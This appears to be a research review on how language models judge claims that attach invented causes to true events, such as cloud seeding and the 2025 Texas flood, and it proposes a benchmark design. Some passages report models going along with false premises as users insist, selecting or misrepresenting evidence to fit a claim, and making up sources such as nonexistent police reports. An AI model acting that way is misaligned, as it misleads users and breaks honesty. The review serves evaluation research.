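The labels are a weak point. AVeriTeC does not report how often annotators agreed on the "conflicting" label, so Xu began an independent check. Two reviewers labelled 20 claims using the same written rules and agreed on 10. One reviewer thought three claims should keep a "conflicting" verdict, and the other chose two different ones. The full check never took place, so the error rates hold only relative to AVeriTeC's labels. The error rates also depend on the hosting service, since gpt-oss-120b gave a different verdict on 22% of claims when another provider ran it with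 the same prompt.

The rates of 21–48% combine "supported" and "refuted" verdicts, but only "supported" would mean accepting an invented cause, so the rates also do not measure how often models accept a false explanation. Under the main prompt, a claim is to be labelled "conflicting" whenever the evidence supports some parts of it and refutes others. The Texas seeding claim would therefore be "conflicting", although it is "refuted" under AVeriTeC's own definitions.

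Models also often fail to take a middle position in written answers. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, put questions about some 13,000 claims to six models from 2025. When the correct label was "mixed", only 4–26% of answers were neutral. Reasoning before answering lowered this share for four of the six models, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 18.5% to 5.0%. The researchers found that reasoning models tended to build up evidence for one side and then answer more decisively.

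### Seeing a cause where none is shown

Psychologists study mistaken beliefs about causes with a task in which the correct answer is that there is no effect. For example, participants may be told that 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who didn't. People often say that the pill works, even though the recovery rate was the same without it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave 1,000 cases of this kind to three models from 2024. Each case listed 20 to 100 patients. The models rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), and the correct rating was always 0.

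| Model | Average rating | Ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Ratings were no lower for invented drugs and diseases than for real treatments such as paracetamol for fever, so the models' prior knowledge probably doesn't explain the errors. A more plausible explanation, which the researchers raise, is that models may avoid the ends of a scale, and here any answer above 0 counted as an error. The researchers also didn't ask the models to work through the numbers step by step, which might have helped with a task that is mostly counting.

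An earlier experiment more closely resembles how false explanations spread. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) gave the same three models 100 research abstracts, each reporting a meaningless correlation, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and US patents, and asked them to write a catchy news headline for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini presented the correlation as a cause, with or without a "may", in 34% and 35% of headlines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so at about the 22% rate that an earlier study had found in press releases written by people.

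In a second version, the user described the finding as causal. All three models then wrote more causal headlines, and GPT-4o mini had the largest increase, at 17%. This matters for fact-checking because people who ask about a false explanation often already believe it. However, a request for a catchy headline invites exaggeration, and a model that writes "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" might still reject that claim if asked whether it was true.

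A larger study from the same group gave similar results for headlines. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, used 1,000 abstracts and found that 17.5% of headlines from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were causal, compared with 28.9% from Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35.4% from GPT-4o mini. They also tested 100 superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. In each case, one witness said the outcome came before its alleged cause, and another mentioned a more plausible cause. The researchers report a stronger bias here than in the headlines. However, they asked how likely the outcome was given the alleged cause, and someone who breaks a mirror may well have bad luck for other reasons.

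No one seems to have repeated these experiments on newer models. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites older work in which models often reported causal relations that did not exist, and tests from 2025 in which DeepSeek, GPT and Claude models still had trouble with complex causal structures. The survey adds that many benchmarks are simplified, so a high score on them would not show that a model has overcome these problems.

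The Texas claim differs from the drug cases because it concerns a single flood, with no comparison group to count. A model has to rely on other cues, such as how closely the two events are related in meaning. In the CLEAR-3K tests, Liu and colleagues found that this similarity influenced models mainly when both statements were true, as they are when a claim invents a link between two real events. Larger models were better at recognising valid explanations but also more likely to infer a cause from similarity alone. Cloud seeding, rain and floods are closely related topics, so the Texas claim could easily lead to this error.

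### Letting a false assumption pass

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to any confident wrong answer that a language model can correct when someone rephrases the question or changes the settings, without adding information.

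Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered trivia questions without web access. For 62–64% of the questions they first got wrong, at least one rephrasing produced the right answer. This figure probably overstates what the models knew, because for a typical question in this group only about one rephrasing in six or eight succeeded, and some of those successes may have been lucky guesses.

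The distinction is useful because one kind of error is easier to correct than the other. Seven correction methods that rely on uncertainty estimates fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but at most 4% of the errors that persisted under every rephrasing. For the Texas claim, this suggests asking "What caused the flood?" as well as "Did cloud seeding cause the flood?". But the trivia questions did not contain planted errors like the one about Moses, so the study is only indirect evidence that a model would overlook a false cause.

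Questions with false assumptions are a closer test. Sathyanathan and colleagues wrote five versions of each question, from a neutral one to a demand for a sourced article supporting the claim. For the Texas claim, the versions would range from "Did cloud seeding cause the flood?" to "Write a report, with citations, on how cloud seeding caused the flood".

Reasoning models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average across all five versions, and 37–70% with the most demanding version. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2–11%, and models still agreed more often as the wording became more insistent.

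The researchers read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of these, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. The model usually made small factual errors as it gathered support, then built on them in later steps. In 43% of the answers, it selected or misrepresented evidence to fit the claim, and in about 12% it made evidence up, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing.

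These results cover claims of all kinds and include no separate figure for causal ones. The closest test of a "why" question about a true event is still NPR's single question about the shelled monastery. All six chatbots corrected that question's false premise.

### Rejecting the true part too

The question "Why did Rainmaker's seeding flight flood the Guadalupe?" assumes that the flight took place, that the river flooded and that the flight caused the flood. A good answer corrects only the last assumption. A model that rejects claims too readily may also deny that the flight took place.

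In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested whether models can tell true assumptions from false ones. They took assumptions from questions about cancer and questions built on Wikidata, a database of facts, and had models judge each one separately.

| Model | Evidence provided | Cancer: false rejected | Cancer: true accepted | Wikidata: false rejected | Wikidata: true accepted |
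|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | four passages | 94% | 42% | 95% | 44% |
| Olmo 3 7B | four passages | 93% | 9% | 82% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | all passages | 100% | 7% | 97% | 9% |

The models caught nearly all the false assumptions but also rejected most of the true ones about cancer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject whatever they can't confirm. Extra reasoning didn't fix this, and with it, Gemini with web search accepted 21% of the true cancer assumptions, down from 31%.

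How much this matters depends on how common false assumptions are. The researchers read 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false assumption in about 13. If 13% of individual assumptions were also false, Gemini would judge about 39% of them correctly at its rates on the cancer set, while accepting every assumption would be correct 87% of the time. At this ratio, simply answering the question also got the best overall score in the study's tests of full answers, even though it rarely corrected a false assumption. Fact-checkers look mainly at suspicious claims, so they see more false assumptions and suspicion is more useful to them, but they still need to accept the true event.

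The true and false assumptions in this study came from different questions, so the results show that models often reject true statements, but not that pairing a true event with a false cause makes them reject the event.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the events were false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A language model trained on such text could learn that after one false statement, the next is more likely to be false. If so, evidence against the seeding story might also lower a model's confidence that the flight took place.

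The effect in the articles is small. When one event is false, the chance that another is false rises from about 2% to about 4%. Labels of this type also record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is right. The clustering is therefore a reason to check models for this error, but it doesn't show that they make it.

### Right label, wrong reason

A model that rejects almost every claim will be right about almost every false one. When Qwen2.5 7B had every passage, it rejected all 100 false assumptions about cancer but also 108 of the 116 true ones, so it probably rejected most of the false ones without identifying what was wrong with them.

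A model can also label a claim correctly from memory, without the right evidence. The test with evidence written for other claims suggested that a small model may repeat what it learned in training. Someone who saw only the labels could not tell that the evidence was irrelevant.

Some evidence suggests that this problem is worse for claims in the middle of the scale. In *Entailed Opinion Matters*, Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict fact-checkers' ratings and examined which words the models gave the most weight, or "attention". Attention fell mainly on relevant keywords and facts for claims rated true or false, but was scattered for half-true claims. Attention is only a rough guide to why a model chose a label, so this result hints at a difference but does not measure how many correct labels had a bad basis.

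*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* notes that existing evaluations of causal reasoning often score only the final answer, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed. Sathyanathan and colleagues read the models' reasoning, but only for wrong answers. Reading the reasoning behind correct answers as well would show how often a model rejected a false explanation by denying the true event or inventing a different cause.

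### Explanations and the conjunction fallacy

In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda. Many people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. P(A and B) can't be higher than P(A), and thinking otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy.

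By the same rule, the claim that one event caused another can't be more probable than the claim that the second event happened. But a cause can make an event easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman found that people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a deadly flood than to an equally deadly flood anywhere in North America.

Tests of recent models give mixed results. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and returns probabilities instead of writing text. Jev answered a classic problem of this kind correctly 500 times out of 500. When the researchers changed the details but kept the logic, it was wrong all 500 times, with average confidence of about 95%.

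They then wrote 30 more problems and collected 15,000 answers, of which 54% were wrong. Jev answered eleven of the problems correctly every time and nine incorrectly every time. On two others, its accuracy was either 0% or 100%, depending on which option came first. Its success on the classic version was therefore weak evidence that it could apply the rule.

General-purpose models seem to do better. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, on 50 items and found violations of the conjunction rule in 0–10% of cases. The two studies used different problems, so differences between the models do not fully explain the gap. Neither study reports separate results for cases where the added detail is a cause.

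Familiarity can mislead a general-purpose model too. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reproduces an answer by OpenAI's o1 to an altered version of the Linda problem. The model recognised the original problem and explained the conjunction fallacy correctly, but gave the standard solution instead of answering the altered question. A model that has seen many fact-checks might recognise a familiar kind of rumour and repeat the usual rebuttal without checking the particular claim.

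A single added sentence can also change a model's estimate considerably. When Cho and Koshiyama added a favourable detail to a scenario, such as a founder's ten years of experience, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet raised their estimates of success by 13–15 percentage points. An unfavourable detail lowered them by 7–10 points. Some change is reasonable because experience is relevant to a company's chances. But the words "because Rainmaker seeded clouds" add no evidence that the river flooded, so they should not raise a model's estimate.

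## Building a benchmark for true events with invented causes

No public dataset appears to isolate claims that attribute a true event to an invented cause. Several come close, but each lacks something needed to test this case.

### The nearest existing datasets

CLEAR-3K, a set of exam questions that Liu and colleagues collected, has almost the right structure. It contains 1,177 pairs in which the reason explains the assertion, 718 in which both statements are true but unconnected, 616 with a false reason and 497 with a false assertion. When Qwen3-32B sorted the pairs into these four groups, it wrongly labeled 195 of the 718 unconnected pairs as explanations. But the items are general facts from school subjects, such as what the cerebellum does. They come with no evidence to search, and a false reason is usually an error about the subject matter rather than an invented event.

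*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,831 questions about real events reported between 2016 and 2025. For each question, a system receives about 20 documents and four options, and has to pick every direct cause of the event. Some of the wrong options are real events that share names or keywords with the event but didn't cause it, like the cloud-seeding flight. The best of 19 teams scored 0.95 out of 1. However, the wrong options come from the same news timelines as the right ones, so none is an invented cause. A system can also compare the four options, whereas a fact-checker usually has a single claim.

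Other datasets are less similar. Si and colleagues built CheckWhy from real cause-and-effect pairs, and its refuting evidence leads to an opposite effect. MontageLie changes only the order of true events. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) introduces 240 Snopes claims that were neither completely true nor completely false, but each has only one label for the whole claim.

None of these datasets shows how a model's verdict on a news claim changes when only the explanation for the event changes. A new benchmark could test this by pairing each event with several explanations.

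### Five versions of each claim

The designers would start with dated events whose cause an official investigation or a scientific consensus has established. They could then search for rumours of false causes in *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025), which contains 118,112 fact-checked claims from 39 organisations. Such rumours are realistic, but models may have seen the fact-checks in training, so the designers would also need to write new false causes for events that attracted no rumours.

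The table shows the five versions for the Texas flood. The last two are made up for illustration.

| Version | Event | Cause | Link | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cause | true | true | true | The Guadalupe flooded on 4 July 2025 because the remnants of Tropical Storm Barry stalled over the area |
| Unconnected cause | true | true | false | The Guadalupe flooded on 4 July 2025 because Rainmaker seeded clouds two days earlier |
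| Invented cause | true | false | false | The Guadalupe flooded on 4 July 2025 because a dam released its water |
| False event | false | true | false | The Guadalupe fell to a record low on 4 July 2025 because Rainmaker seeded clouds two days earlier |
| Nothing true | false | false | false | The Guadalupe fell to a record low on 4 July 2025 because engineers shut a dam upstream |

The other three of the eight combinations are impossible because a true link requires a true event and a true cause.

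*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) uses a similar design for image captions. The researchers add one detail to a correct description, then replace that detail with a slightly altered, false one. The two texts share most of their words, so a difference in a model's response probably comes from the added detail.

The invented causes are the hardest part to write, because the designers must show that the causes never happened. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes 540 invented claims. The researchers searched for matching records and confirmed that the web pages they had collected didn't mention the invented subject. For a causal claim, an empty search is weak evidence that the cause never happened, so the designers should choose causes that would have left a record. A large dam release, for example, should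 show up in downstream flow measurements.

The same researchers screened their first 561 candidates to avoid claims that a small model would accept without supporting information. This screening makes sense for studying how false beliefs spread, but a benchmark that measures how often models accept false causes should keep the most convincing ones.

An invented cause should also involve a real dam, company or storm, not a made-up one, so that evidence can refute it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use invented places in statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They label these statements neither true nor false, because a model should have no knowledge for or against them.

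False causes must also sound as plausible as true ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) includes 166 fabricated health claims, and 82% of them seemed absurd to annotators. A model could reject claims like these because they sound odd. To prevent this, designers could have people who don't know the answers rate the plausibility of every version, then rewrite the versions that stand out.

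Disputed causes belong in a separate group. Cao and colleagues describe a flood for which heavy rainfall is the right answer and climate warming is only background. This is reasonable for picking the most direct cause, but the claim that warming contributed to a flood may still be true. FACTors includes 2,977 claims that more than one organisation checked, and those with conflicting verdicts would suit this group. Each label needs a date, and the results for false causal links should exclude the group.

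### Labels and a rule for the whole claim

Annotators would label the event, then the cause, then the link as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". For the link, they could also choose "disputed". If the evidence refutes the event or the cause, the link is automatically labelled "refuted". If there is too little evidence about the cause, annotators should still judge the link, because other evidence may rule the link out.

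They should also have to quote the evidence behind every "refuted" label. *VeriTrail* required this for the label "At Least One Part is Refuted" and used a separate label for insufficient evidence. The researchers later merged the two labels into "Not Fully Supported", but a benchmark for false causes needs to keep them separate.

A written rule would then determine the rating of the whole claim:

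- True: the evidence supports all three parts.
- Partly true: the evidence supports at least one part and refutes at least one.
- False: the evidence refutes at least one part and supports none.
- Unsettled: the evidence refutes no part but does not support all three.

This rule makes the Texas seeding claim partly true, although PolitiFact rated it False. A stricter rule would follow *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), which scores several properties of a claim, such as its truth and whether it omits important context, and uses the worst score to determine the overall result. Applying that approach to the three parts would make the seeding claim false.

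Either rule can work if the prompt states it, so that a model doesn't lose marks for following a different fact-checker's scale. Because the dataset stores a label for each part, researchers who prefer the strict rule can recalculate the ratings.

### When annotators disagree

Causal links are hard to label consistently. In Cao and colleagues' project, three annotators rated the causal relation between each pair of events as absent, moderate or strong. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.51. α equals 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) and is interpreted like κ.

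The designers already know the answer for each of the five versions, so if annotators disagree about one, the claim is probably ambiguous or evidence is missing. The designers should correct or remove that claim. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives the example of an ambiguous claim on which two annotators make the same mistake. It distinguishes this from lasting differences between annotators, such as expertise, and from lapses due to tiredness or distraction. Designers could estimate how common lapses are by having annotators relabel some claims a few weeks later.

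When annotators disagree about a disputed cause, their disagreement is useful information. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a growing literature arguing that reducing several judgements to a majority label can discard meaningful information. If three of five annotators choose "disputed" and two choose "refuted", the dataset should record 60% and 40%. VeriTrail used the majority label for 81% of its claims and the author's own label for the rest. Using the author's label is practical, but it treats one person's view of the difficult cases as the correct answer.

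Keeping the annotators' votes may also help with causes a speaker only hints at. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments with unstated parts, a model trained on the spread of votes found 70.6% of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so the votes may not account for the whole gain.

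### Controls against shortcuts

If every claim in the benchmark were partly true, a model that always answered "partly true" would get a perfect score. The fully true and fully false versions prevent this. CLEAR-3K shows why the benchmark needs claims with true causes. Llama 3.2 1B rejected almost every reason it was given, so it rejected 87% of the unconnected reasons, more than Qwen3-32B did, but recognised only 12% of the valid explanations.

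A model might also guess the label from the way a claim is written. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested this on TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark of common misconceptions. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and the number of negative words. Without the questions, it distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In another benchmark, HaluEval QA, false answers averaged 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, so length alone was a strong clue.

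The designers should run the same kind of test on the text of their claims, as Zhang and colleagues did with a shortcut for CoVer. All versions of a claim must go together into either the training data or the test data, because a classifier could otherwise learn about an event from one version and apply that knowledge to another. Namjoo and colleagues dealt with the problem by deleting the most revealing pairs, which reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528, close to chance. Rewriting the claims would preserve more of them, but someone would have to recheck the labels.

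Single words can also reveal the answer. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, trained classifiers on the 40 most frequent words in each of several dozen datasets. In one dataset, nearly all tweets that mentioned politicians were labelled false. A causal benchmark would have the same problem if cloud seeding appeared only in false claims. One solution is to use each cause twice, once for the event it really caused and once for an unrelated event. For example, a storm that flooded one town could be the false explanation for a power cut elsewhere that week.

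Each claim should also contain the names and dates that a checker needs. Thibault and colleagues had people review claims from 29 datasets, and every reviewer found at least half impossible to assess without searching for more information. Some were too vague to assess even with a search.

Paraphrases would test whether a verdict depends on wording. Each claim could appear in three versions, one with "because", one with "led to" and one as two sentences with "as a result". The description of the event must stay the same in all three. The researchers would report how often a model gives all three versions the same verdict.

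### Keeping the answer out of the test

A model can get the answer from its training data or from a search. Researchers usually guard against the first by using claims that appeared after the model's cut-off date. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits about 20,000 Chinese news claims by date for each model tested. VeriTaS gains new claims every quarter.

However, a model's training data may still cover claims that postdate its cut-off. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having six models write fact-checks from memory, then comparing the evidence with that in the published fact-checks. It flagged 17–29% of post-cut-off claims as potentially contaminated, and found that such contamination raised macro-F1 by up to 11.34 points. The flags are approximate, since the two main flagging methods matched human judgement on 76% and 82% of a sample.

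He and colleagues found that models could often verify a new claim from older public knowledge. For causal claims, this may be a legitimate skill. A model that rejects the Texas claim because it learned that cloud seeding adds little rain is reasoning as a good fact-checker would. The benchmark should report flagged claims separately instead of deleting them.

Web searches for evidence need stricter control. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) removes results from more than 150 fact-checking domains and uses a search-engine filter to exclude pages published after the claim. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that such date filters are unreliable. They searched Google for evidence on 393 forecasting questions, limiting results to pages from before each question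 opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer.

Some of those pages had changed since publication, and others showed the wrong date. For example, a 2016 article about missiles had a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or saved copies of the web from before the cut-off. The benchmark's designers could save one collection of pages on the day of the claim and another after investigators have reported. The difference between a system's scores on the two collections would show how much it depends on later findings.

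The second collection would need exclusion rules. *RAEGNet* (2026) excludes fact-checks and any page that states a verdict on the claim, but allows later investigations and official documents that provide evidence without a verdict. An audit prompt in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) flags only pages that contain the exact test question with its answer, so it would find a leaked copy of the benchmark but miss a news story that rejected the same rumour in other words.

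Strict filters can also remove too much evidence. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), excluding fact-checking sites and words such as "debunk" left 667 claims with no evidence. Designers should check that the remaining pages still justify each label. If the pages don't, the correct answer for that test is "not enough evidence".

### Metrics

No single score covers everything that can go wrong. The benchmark would need at least these six:

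- Accuracy on a part = claims with the correct label for that part ÷ all claims
- All parts correct = claims with the correct label for all three parts ÷ all claims
- False-link acceptance rate = claims with a true event and a false link that the model rates true ÷ all claims with a true event and a false link
- True-event rejection rate = claims with a true event that the model labels "refuted" ÷ all claims with a true event
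- Squared rating error = Σ(r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)² ÷ n
- Brier score = Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)² ÷ n

In the squared rating error, r̂ᵢ is the model's rating for claim i, rᵢ is the correct rating and n is the number of claims. False counts as 0, partly true as 1 and true as 2, so calling a false claim true adds four times as much error as calling it partly true. "Unsettled" has no value on this scale, so the researchers should report those answers separately. In the Brier score, pᵢ is the model's probability that the link is true, and oᵢ is 1 if it is true and 0 if not.

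The next table shows what three models would score on a benchmark with equal numbers of the five versions if each gave the same answer every time.

| Constant answer | Rating correct | All parts correct | False links accepted | True events rejected | True causes accepted | Squared rating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts are true | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.4 |
| Event and cause true, link false | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |
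| Nothing is true | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.4 |

The model that always answers "partly true" looks best on several measures. It accepts no false links, rejects no true events and has a low squared error because its answer is never more than one step from the correct answer. The problem shows only in its failure to accept any true cause and its low score for getting all parts right. The designers could reduce its advantage by including more fully true and fully false claims.

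Accuracy on the link has a similar weakness, because four of the five versions have a false link and a model that always rejects the link scores 80%. Liu and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both kinds of error into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of true links the model accepted, FN the number of true links it rejected, TN the number of false links it rejected, and FP the number of false links it accepted. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. On pairs of true statements in CLEAR-3K, Qwen3-32B scored 0.55 and Llama 3.2 1B scored −0.01.

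The Brier score also needs a baseline. A model that always gave a 20% chance that the link was true, whatever the claim, would score 0.16 on this benchmark, so a model with a higher score does worse than that constant guess. Because the Brier score combines accuracy with calibration, researchers should also check calibration separately by grouping claims by the model's stated probability and comparing that probability with the share of links in each group that are true. If a model gives 50 links a probability of about 80% and only 20 of them are true, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group.

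Sample size determines how precise the rates are. Suppose a model accepts 44 of 200 claims with a true event and a false link. Its false-link acceptance rate is 22%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 17–28%. If a second model accepted 30 of 200 separate claims, or 15%, the difference could be due to chance. Testing both models on the same claims usually gives a more precise comparison. Researchers would need about four times as many claims to halve the width of the interval.

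The calculation assumes 200 independent claims. If they came from 100 events, with an invented and an unconnected cause for each, a model with accurate information about an event would probably get both claims right. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two answers, the 200 claims would provide as much information as about 154 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 16–29%. The researchers should also report the rate separately for invented and unconnected causes, because a model can reject an invented cause without judging whether it led to the event.

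### Direct questions, ordinary chat and full pipelines

A model that rejects a false cause when asked about it directly may accept it in conversation, so the benchmark should present each claim in more than one way. A direct question would ask the model to label each of the three parts, rate the claim overall and give a probability for the link. In an ordinary chat, the user would assume the claim is true while asking for something else, such as reading suggestions for a school report on how cloud seeding caused the Texas flood.

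*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind on seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements in five languages. In one condition, they asked the models whether the statement was true. In the others, a student or professor mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or academic papers. Most models objected less often in these conversations than when asked directly, and across all models only 65.3% of the conversational answers contained an objection. Models also objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend. The statements came from exam questions, so the results don't show how often a model would fail to object to a false cause.

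Evaluating a full pipeline requires a record of its intermediate steps. Pavlíček and colleagues separate four operations: retrieving passages, deciding what to search for next, selecting passages for the model to read, and judging the claim. They save the selected passages for every verdict, so they can tell whether an error arose before or after the model had the evidence. A causal benchmark should also save the sub-claims, so that researchers can check whether splitting the claim removed the causal link. Running the same pipeline with the annotators' evidence would show how much of the error comes from the search.

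Researchers can't limit a commercial chatbot that searches the live web to a saved collection of pages. They could instead ask about new rumours before the first fact-check appears, as Full Fact did. They could also invent the causes themselves and keep them private, so the chatbot would have no published fact-check to find.

### Grading the written correction

A chat answer has no verdict label, so evaluators have to judge what it tells the user. *Pushback in a Haystack* sorts phrases into explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise, and confirmation. In 29.4% of the conversational answers, models combined pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the pushback second. The answers averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback.

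The wording of the models' answers affected what readers believed. The researchers asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading models' answers to them. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statements inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, ratings changed significantly only when confirmation came before indirect pushback. The topics were technical, so a correction about a news event might be easier to understand.

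This scheme needs one change for partly true claims. Confirming that the Guadalupe flooded is correct, but the original categories would count it as agreement with the user's statement. Graders should instead connect each phrase to the event, the cause or the link. For each answer, they would record:

1. whether it accepts the true event;
2. whether it is right about the alleged cause;
3. whether it explicitly rejects the link, and how early;
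4. whether the evidence supports its reason for rejecting the link;
5. whether it gives the established cause;
6. whether it adds any new false statement.

An answer could then get credit for a correct verdict but fail on its reasoning. In the CANDY project, annotators read 22,000 explanations from eleven models and found flaws in 4,891, including 428 where the model had reached the correct verdict. The most common flaw overall was fabricated support, such as a police report that didn't exist. Two people labelled each explanation (κ = 0.76), and a third settled disagreements.

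A language model could do much of this grading. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with people on the type of English phrase almost as well as they agreed with one another (κ = 0.78 versus 0.82). Those figures don't cover whether the reason for rejecting a link is correct. Judging that also requires the evidence, so people should check a sample of those grades before researchers rely on them.
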